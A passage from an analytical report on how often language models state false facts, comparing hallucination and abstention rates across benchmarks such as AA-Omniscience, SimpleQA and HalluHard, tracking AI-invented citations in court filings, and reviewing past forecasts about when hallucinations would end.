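| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 20 | 57% | ≈86% | 37% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (max) | 40 | ≈61% | 55% | 21% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (max) | 43 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
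| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 43 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Autumn 2026, new questions | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | ≈69% | 22% |
| Autumn 2026, new questions | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | ≈59% | 11% | 5% |

Claude Fable 5 appears twice because its published figures changed between June and August, probably due to a change of grader. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the successive graders as Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and, since August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives the model a conditional rate of 55% at launch, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63.6% in September. Claude Opus 5's conditional rate also rose, from 50% in July to about 62% in August, as implied by its August accuracy of 61% and net score of 37.

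The new grader seems to have counted fewer of Fable 5's replies as partial or not attempted and more as correct. The model's overall error rate barely changed, from 21% to 22%. The conditional rate is more sensitive because it divides by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, which is small for a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Regrading a few replies can move it several points. The overall error rate looks safer for comparisons across graders.

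In October 2026 the company also changed the questions. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, it dropped saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. But Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. Carbon's 5% is directly comparable only with Fable 5.1's 22% in the row above it.

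These rankings probably predate the November releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, neither of which is among the leaders on the page.

Some rows in the table include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's service passes questions that trigger its safety filters to another model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so Fable 5's own error rate could be slightly higher or lower than the rate in the table.

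### Accuracy rose more steadily than errors fell

OpenAI's models are the best example of this because six of them came out within about a year. The first three rows below come from one set of March 2026 results, all scored by the same grader.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 80% | 45% |
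| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | ≈86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | ≈58% | 92% | ≈40% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | ≈62% | 51% | ≈20% |

The last two rows are estimates because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both conditional rates and a 4-point gain in accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. The estimates are based on the assumption that Astra's net score at the "max" setting was close to its scores of 43 and 44 at two lower settings.

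Accuracy fell only once in this series, by 3 points. The overall error rate fell by 17 points, rose by 13, fell by 8, rose slightly and then halved. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have suggested that OpenAI was quickly eliminating false answers, but the error rate rose again with GPT-5.2. Both changes came mainly from how often the model answered when it didn't have the right answer.

Anthropic's models moved the other way in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its conditional rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If Opus 5's accuracy was between 55% and 61%, its overall error rate was 3 to 4 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.1 likewise answered more questions incorrectly than Fable 5, and attempted 93.4% of all questions. Its shares of correct and incorrect answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net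 score stayed at 43.

### Size and errors in open models

Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models. Artificial Analysis sometimes infers size from accuracy, and suggested on that basis that Fable 5 could be larger than earlier public Claude models. That may well be right, but the inference can't be used as evidence that size improves accuracy, because it already assumes this. Open models provide better evidence because their parameter counts are public. Among them, larger models are clearly more accurate, but The Decoder reports no such relationship between size and the conditional rate.

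Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family allows a fairly clean comparison because its models belong to one generation. These are their results on the original questions in March 2026.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 37% | 36% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | 70% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% | 70% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| 35 billion | 20% | 84% | 67% |
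| 122 billion | 25% | 85% | 64% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | 61% |

From 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 19 points but the overall error rate fell by only 8 points. The other 10 or so points came from a drop in abstentions and partial answers. A larger model may have a plausible candidate for more questions, including some that a smaller model would have given no definite answer to. If the conditional rate had stayed at 80%, the largest model would have been wrong on about 55% of questions instead of 61%.

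The smallest model has the lowest error rate in the family because it gave a definite answer to only 37% of the questions, though nearly all of those answers were wrong. Similarly, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest conditional rate in September 2026, at 1%. A low rate on this measure is not evidence of how many facts a model can recall.

Large open models with similar accuracy can also have very different error rates. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z AI, answered 27% of the questions correctly and 25% incorrectly, while the largest Qwen3.5 model answered 31% correctly and 61% incorrectly. At the test's launch, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, had a better net score than larger and newer versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional rate was only 51%.

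Scale therefore reduces false answers on this test, but slowly, and a change in answering policy can easily outweigh its effect. A model with the largest Qwen3.5 model's conditional rate of 89% would need an accuracy of about 95% to match Carbon's overall error rate of 5%.

### Changing the policy without changing the knowledge

Three pairs of models from the March 2026 results come close to an experiment on answering policy, because in each pair the later model was slightly less accurate than the earlier one but gave far fewer wrong answers.

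| Earlier and later model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% → 55.3% | 40.1% → 22.3% | 27 |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 29.3% → 26.9% | 63.9% → 24.9% | 16 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, its February 2026 update | 24.9% → 20.2% | 68.4% → 38.6% | 6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would have lost about 25 points of accuracy if it had reached its error rate by withholding Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random, but it lost less than 1. It probably abstained mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong, although it may also have learned some new facts that made up for correct answers it no longer gave. GLM-5 is also a new generation, so it too may have learned new facts. The two MiMo models, from the electronics company Xiaomi, are versions of one product, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain their results.

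Reasoning before answering also changes a model's results without making the model larger. GPT-5 answered 28% of questions correctly and 62% wrongly at its "minimal" reasoning setting, compared with 37% correctly and 47% wrongly at "low". This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can recall more of their stored facts when they first work through intermediate steps. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, though. When GPT-5.2 moved from "medium" to "xhigh", its correct answers rose from 38% to 44% of the questions, and its wrong answers rose from 38% to 45%. It answered more questions at the higher setting, but about half of the extra answers were wrong.

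These error rates allow a rough estimate of how much of each company's progress came from its policy on when a model should abstain. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall error rate fell from 41% to 5%. At the older model's conditional rate of 88%, Carbon would have been wrong on about 36% of questions, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining more often when it lacked the answer. Between Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, the error rate fell from 31% to 22%, but it would have fallen to about 15% at the older model's conditional rate. Fable 5.1 had far more facts to draw on, but it also answered a larger share of the questions it couldn't get right, which offset part of the gain.

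These comparisons span different question sets and graders, so the split is only approximate. But the gap between 36% and 5% is far larger than any difference graders have produced.

### What abstaining costs

Out of 100 questions on version 1.1, Fable 5.1 answers about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and does not fully answer 10. Carbon answers about 59 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and does not fully answer about 37. About one in four of Fable 5.1's full answers is wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's.

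Carbon answers more cautiously, with 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The 9 lost answers aren't an exact measure of the effect of abstention, because the two models contain different facts and Carbon may have recalled fewer to begin with. Measuring that effect would require forcing Carbon to answer every question and counting its correct answers to those it had previously declined.

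A model more cautious than Carbon seems likely to give far fewer correct answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest conditional rate on version 1.1, 4%, so its overall error rate was below 4%. But its net score was no higher than the third-placed model's 46, so its accuracy was at most about 48%. Compared with Argon, Carbon gave at least 10 more correct answers per 100 questions, and at most about 3 more wrong ones.

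Developers now have some incentive to make this exchange. Since January 2026, AA-Omniscience has been part of the company's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several tests. Accuracy currently counts for 10% of the index and the conditional rate for 5%. For a model that is right on 60% of the questions and wrong on 20%, replacing one more abstention with a guess would raise the index score only if the guess had at least a 77% chance of being right. This threshold is much higher than the net score's 50% because the conditional rate has a small denominator, so each wrong guess raises it substantially.

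This is unlike nine of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, which gave no credit for abstaining. It may have contributed to the lower conditional rates of late 2026, but it didn't guarantee them, because GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% months after the index adopted the test.

### The same models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which has different questions written by people, provides a check on these results. Kalai and colleagues' scores from February 2026 can be converted to error rates in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 71%, and it scored 43 when a point was deducted for each wrong answer without the prompt mentioning the penalty. If both scores come from the same answers, it was wrong on 28% of questions. The table compares these estimates, and OpenAI's published figures for its smaller models, with the March 2026 results on AA-Omniscience. The reasoning settings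 may not match exactly.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | AA-Omniscience, right | AA-Omniscience, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 91% | 16% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 41% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 41% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 46% | 32% |
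| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 56% | 40% |

The two tests give fairly similar rates of wrong answers for each model, differing by 15 points or less. AA-Omniscience also shows the large drop in wrong answers from o4-mini to GPT-5 mini, while accuracy hardly changed.

The ranking of models by recall depends on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 points behind GPT-5 on SimpleQA but 5 points ahead of it on AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA covers things like awards and dates of general interest, whereas AA-Omniscience concentrates on professional subjects, and the developers may have trained on different mixtures of text. Any single measure of a model's knowledge therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. Rankings also vary by subject within AA-Omniscience. When it launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok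 4 in health and science.

SimpleQA also provides the best evidence that error rates depend on more than a model's policy on when to abstain. Both o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro answered about 99% of its questions, but the share of wrong answers was 75% for o4-mini and 28% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that recalls many more facts states fewer falsehoods, even if it always guesses. How much of this difference comes from scale is unknown, because the models come from different companies that haven't published their sizes. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, so some of its answers may also be in later training data.

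AA-Omniscience is less exposed to that problem because most of its questions are private. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found almost no difference (a correlation of 0.991 and an average gap of 0.2 points). This mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If developers train on the public questions in future, the gap should widen.

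### Hard questions and small error rates

Like SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience is designed to be hard, so its error rates don't apply to everyday questions. The next section covers error rates in ordinary use and with web search.

Replacing easy questions also makes it harder to track error rates over many years. Each time the developers remove questions that most models now answer correctly, the measured error rate rises, and the new results no longer reflect progress on those questions. A series assembled from several versions could look like a plateau even if models were improving on every question. Speech recognition researchers avoided this problem by using the same Switchboard recordings for two decades, though the test had many other faults.

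As with SimpleQA, the grader has no separate category for hedged wrong answers, so the rates above are upper estimates of strictly confident errors.

When the error rate is as low as 5%, faults in the answer key start to matter. The developers corrected ambiguous and mistaken questions they found in the original version, but no one has published an estimate of how many remain. If about 3% of the new key were faulty, as with SimpleQA's, those faults could account for up to two-thirds of Carbon's apparent errors. Removing saturated questions may make the problem worse, as selecting hard images did for ImageNet-Hard.

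The grader and the people who publish the results also make mistakes. In March 2026 the results page listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%. Its rate at launch was 48%, so the 0% probably reflects missing data.

Chance is a smaller concern. Artificial Analysis runs each model once on the 3,000 questions, which gives Carbon's error rate a margin of about 0.8 points either way. That margin is small enough to distinguish Carbon clearly from Fable 5.1, but it will soon be too large to track further progress. If a later model had a true error rate of 4%, one run would often fail to show that it was better. Carbon's 4.6% is about 140 wrong answers, few enough for a small team to check each one against its source, as Vasudevan and colleagues did with 676 apparent mistakes on ImageNet.

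## Long answers, web search and everyday use

Most of the results so far come from short questions that models answered from memory. In everyday use, people often ask for an explanation, follow up with more questions and let the chatbot search the web. A long answer contains many claims, so graders usually check each one separately and report the share that fail.

This share is already small on well-documented topics. OpenAI measured it for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, using the same tests with web browsing off and on.

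| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Even at 1%, an answer with 12 claims would contain at least one error about one time in nine if the errors were independent.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, reports an average hallucination rate of 64.8% for the same model, gpt-5-thinking, without web search. It covers more obscure subjects than LongFact and defines failure more strictly.

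### How HalluHard checks an answer

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so that models could have seen them in training. After each of the first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

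For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims that have a reference and picks up to five from each answer. GPT-5 mini then searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds per claim. It can read whole documents, including PDFs, whereas older graders used only the snippets on a results page. It checks whether the cited source exists and has the right details, and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

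In one example, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but described the benchmark as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The description was wrong, because SimpleQA required questions whose answers don't change over time.

This standard is stricter than truth because a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong source for it, and a model without search has to produce its sources from memory. The rates therefore overstate how many claims are false, though a reader who relies on a wrong citation is still misled.

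Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks each one as a whole. An answer fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function in a real software library. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per answer in programming.

### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models from late 2025 both with and without web search.

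| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest average error rate of any model without search, and Opus 4.5 had the lowest with it. Search halved Opus 4.5's overall rate, but Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. Each comparison uses at most 1,500 claims or 600 programming answers per model, so either increase could be due to chance.

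Model size also made a difference, but less than search did. Without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. That is a drop of 13 points, compared with 30 points when Opus 4.5 could search. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so we can't calculate how much the rate fell per tenfold increase in scale.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the "low" setting, 33.5% at "medium" and 25.7% at "high". Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, but the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. If the rate stays constant, an answer with more claims contains more unsupported ones.

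Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the fields that require citations but fell in programming, probably because the programming follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

The automatic grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, and agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The grader matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. If every mismatch were a supported claim that the grader had rejected, the mismatches would account for about 12 percentage points of Opus 4.5's 30% error rate with search. Some mismatches were presumably unsupported claims that the grader had accepted, and ten answers are too few to estimate the proportion.

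### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from claims that the cited source doesn't support. A claim can have both problems. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of claims that had a correct reference but weren't supported by it.

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported claim | Correct reference, failed anyway |
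|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 23% |

Web search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of claims that misdescribed a correctly cited paper for Opus 4.5, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2.

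One reason, Fan and colleagues suggest, is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, whose text it could read. A model that finds a paper's title and abstract but not its contents can cite the paper correctly and still guess at the details.

### How a search goes wrong

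Search works best on questions with one short answer that appears on some web page. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, whereas GPT-5 got about half right from memory. Faults in SimpleQA's answer key could account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%. Turning on search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the improvement from search doesn't come from scaling.

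*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains why other questions are harder. It describes a test of six models with web search, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, researchers asked the models questions in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, based on BBC News reports. To answer correctly, a model has to understand the question, retrieve a document that contains the answer, and extract the right fact. A wrong name in the question can misdirect the search. The document it retrieves may lack the fact, or be in a language the model handles poorly.

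Suppose a model without search gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. With search, it finds a page containing the answer for 90 questions but misreads three of those pages. It finds no such page for the other ten, which are likely to be obscure, so it answers from memory and gets six wrong. Its error rate falls from 40% to 9%, and most of the remaining errors come from failed retrieval. Without search, the model might have correctly answered some of the three questions it misread pages for.

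A larger model may write better search queries and misread fewer pages, but it can't retrieve a page that doesn't exist or that the search engine doesn't return. In those cases it can avoid a false answer only by reporting that it found nothing.

Legal questions add another difficulty, because the answer often depends on how a rule applies to particular facts. One HalluHard question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A search can find the rule on such testimony but may not settle how it applies. This may be why search helped less with law than with medicine. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve documents before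 answering.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests memory and search separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes four parts: Parametric, for short questions answered from memory; Search, for questions answered with a search tool; Grounding, for answers based on a supplied document; and Multimodal, for questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes that search tools help, but notes that Google built the benchmark and a Google model leads it. Google accepts other companies' models and keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

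A gap between the Parametric and Search scores doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two parts use different tasks. OpenAI's browsing results and HalluHard's are better evidence of that effect, since the same model was tested on the same questions with and without search.

### The same questions every day

Benchmarks usually put each question to a model once, or a few times on the same day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

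The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The errors tended to involve facts that vary with time or place. Chatbots sometimes gave an outdated policy or figure as current. Several stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations, though a short caveat would have made the answers correct. In a few cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and one stopped answering coherently.

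Many of these are confident factual errors. Unlike an obscure birthday, the correct rule is usually on a government website, but the chatbot has to check whether its stored version is out of date or whether the answer depends on where the user lives.

Asking the same question every day reveals errors that a single test would miss. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in ten would pass a one-day test nine times out of ten. But 70 answers to one question give little information about other questions, and each of the 22 questions makes up 4.5% of the set. Full Fact's results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of error chatbots make, and of how stable their answers are, than of an overall error rate.

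### The disappearing invented reference

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and there is good evidence that they have become rarer. Smith and colleagues found that larger models produced better references from memory, and in HalluHard search removed most of the bad ones. In work reported in November 2026, Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University re-ran 50 published model behaviours on 20 models to see how they had changed over time. Nearly half had almost vanished, after about 16 months on average, and the newest models rarely invented references.

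Researchers write about a failure when current models show it clearly, so published failures aren't a random sample of errors. Publication gives developers a reason to fix those failures, so errors that nobody has described may last longer. The re-test also can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that didn't exist and some about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contains nothing about a made-up title, but enough about an obscure paper for a plausible guess that is occasionally right. If so, more training data could turn some abstentions into wrong answers before it turns them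 into right ones. Similarly, the larger Qwen3.5 models abstained less often than the smaller ones.

### Invented cases in court

Invented references keep turning up in court documents. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting examples of such filings in April 2025.

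Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It usually excludes cases with only allegations, and it isn't meant to cover every fake citation in a court filing. Willison (2025) recorded its total in May 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) in December, and Vaquill, a legal software vendor, in October 2026. The April figure is Charlotin's own, and the latest is from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

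| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

A running total like this can only rise, apart from corrections, so the number of new cases in each period is more informative. In May 2025, Willison counted 20 cases from that month. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, or about 154 a month. The quarterly number then fell to 435 in the second quarter and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 cases a little over halfway through the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

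The decline may be smaller than it looks, because cases take time to reach the list. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 of the 2,334 cases for the years before 2026. At the end of December 2025, the list had only about 712 cases. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, Charlotin added some 230 older cases later, about a quarter of the pre-2026 total. Similar additions would raise the third-quarter figure to roughly the level of the first quarter.

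Growth of the whole list, which doesn't depend on how cases are dated, has slowed too. Charlotin added about 5.2 cases a day between late December and 10 October, and about 3.4 a day over the next six weeks. This pace depends partly on how much time he and the people who send him cases spend on the work. The rapid growth of 2025 has probably ended, but it's too early to say how fast the number of new cases is falling.

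### More incidents from a lower error rate

The number of cases could have grown in 2025 even if models were inventing fewer references per answer. The number of invented references that reach a court is roughly

filings drafted with AI × references per filing × share invented × share that nobody catches before filing

The table gives made-up figures for two years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
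|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| References per filing | 10 | 10 |
| Share invented | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of those not caught | 10% | 20% |
| Invented references filed | 200 | 1,000 |

The model's error rate falls by a factor of four, but five times as many invented references reach the court.

Hicks cites some evidence that AI use has grown. In a Law360 Pulse survey, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain a roughly sevenfold rise in monthly cases, but the survey didn't cover people representing themselves, who are involved in most of the listed cases. People who already used AI may also have started using it for more of each document.

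AI-generated text in court filings doesn't always come from the newest models. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a blog post by guestposter (2026), quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case. The *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during a web search. People who rely on a search page or a free app may be using a weaker model than those at the top of a leaderboard. Courts also take time to rule, so some decisions concern text that a model wrote months earlier.

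Careless checking is easier to document in individual cases than to measure. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer in Alabama who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. People may also check less as models improve, because they have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. On the other hand, judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, which would raise the number of recorded cases even if the number of invented references stayed the same.

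The list gives no error rate per answer, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares more than 955 listed US cases with about 40 million US court cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells legal software, notes that this counts only hallucinations somebody caught. The 40 million also includes cases in which nobody used AI. If one case in 20 involved an AI-drafted filing, the rate among those would be about one in 2,000.

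The errors may also be becoming harder to count. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern in research questions, where search removed most bad references but left many claims that the cited papers didn't support. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studied which lawyers file such briefs, explains that Charlotin's database does include false quotes and misrepresented cases. But these are harder to spot than invented cases, because finding them requires reading the judgment rather than just looking up the case. A fall in the number of recorded cases could therefore partly reflect a shift towards errors that courts are less likely to notice.

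## Forecasts of residual error, past and present

Several forecasters who predicted the end of hallucinations gave a date or a number, so their forecasts can be checked against what happened. The first deadlines have now passed. However, most of these forecasters left out the set of questions, the definition of an error, or both.

### Promises from 2023

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at a university in Delhi. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist there who used AI to invent recipes, asked him about made-up ingredients. Altman replied that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it. He also said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*).

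Altman's deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI missed it, and people were still talking about hallucinations after it passed. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, answered 75% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. The large drop came in August, after the deadline, when gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly, but the larger GPT-5 still got about 44% wrong.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) was a more exact version of the same question. It compared new products with GPT-4 at its release, had a deadline of 30 June 2025, and resolved as no. Forecasters put the chance at only 10% by the end, but their combined score over the two years was −85.7. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored zero, so they must have thought a fivefold improvement likely for much of that time.

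Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, went further in June 2023 and wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, offered to bet $25,000. Marcus later reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time, though Suleyman may have put it differently.

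If the limit is a 20% error rate, whether the forecast succeeded depends on the test. Among the leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 28% of SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 30%, and the best system on HalluHard failed on 30% even with web search. But gpt-5-thinking got only 1% to 4% of its claims wrong in long answers on well-documented subjects. Suleyman named no test, so he could cite the last result as success, and Marcus could cite the others as failure. Taken in its ordinary sense, though, the forecast failed. In November 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance at 8% in the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025*.

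### A straight line to zero

In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, an article that seems to date from early 2025, software usability specialist Jakob Nielsen fitted regression lines to hallucination rates from a public leaderboard. Among 72 models with known release dates, the rate fell by 3 percentage points a year, which would bring it to zero in February 2027. Among 62 models whose size he could find or estimate, it fell by 3 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. That trend would reach zero at about 10 trillion parameters, a size Nielsen also expected models to reach around 2027.

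The agreement between the two dates is weaker support than it looks. Both of Nielsen's lines come from the same leaderboard, and newer models have tended to be larger, so the lines partly reflect the same trend.

A bigger problem is that the line is straight. If it reaches zero in February 2027, it reaches an impossible error rate of −3% a year later. The same line puts the rate at 6% in February 2025. If the rate halved every year from then, it would be 1.5% in February 2027 and would never reach zero. The two shapes would be hard to tell apart with data as scattered as Nielsen's.

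The leaderboard also tests faithfulness to a source rather than recall. Models summarise a document, and a detector looks for statements that the document doesn't support. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of what a model recalls from memory.

Nielsen himself expected hallucinations to be insignificant in most domains by 2027, but not to reach zero, because the last cases are usually the hardest. He wanted to judge AI against the people realistically available for a job, and cited a 2005 study that found factual errors in 61% of stories in American newspapers. Zero by February is now out of the question, because the most accurate model is wrong on 22% of AA-Omniscience's hard questions. Nobody can score his forecast of "insignificant" hallucinations, because the term has no threshold.

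### A forecast for speech recognition

In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, published in August 2021, the speech researcher Awni Hannun argued that word error rates on the two most studied tests had saturated and that newer tests would soon follow as models grew. He predicted that by 2030, and possibly much sooner, researchers would stop writing papers whose only result was a lower error rate on a standard test. He thought systems had reached, or would soon reach, the lowest possible error rate on out-of-context clips shorter than ten seconds.

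With four years left, much of this looks reasonable. The Switchboard record of 4.3%, set the same year, still seems to stand. But about half of that 4.3% came from the reference transcripts and scoring, so the lack of improvement in published rates was poor evidence that recognisers had reached a true minimum. Developers also still compete on error rates, and a leaderboard compared 86 systems in March 2026.

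Hannun's forecast for voice assistants has been his least accurate. He expected only incremental progress because assistants still had to learn to sustain a conversation and answer questions on any subject, and he didn't think anyone would solve that by 2030. Within two years of his forecast, ChatGPT was doing both, though its answers were not always true. That advance came from a neighbouring field, and Hannun had predicted progress in his own fairly well.

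### The sceptics' record

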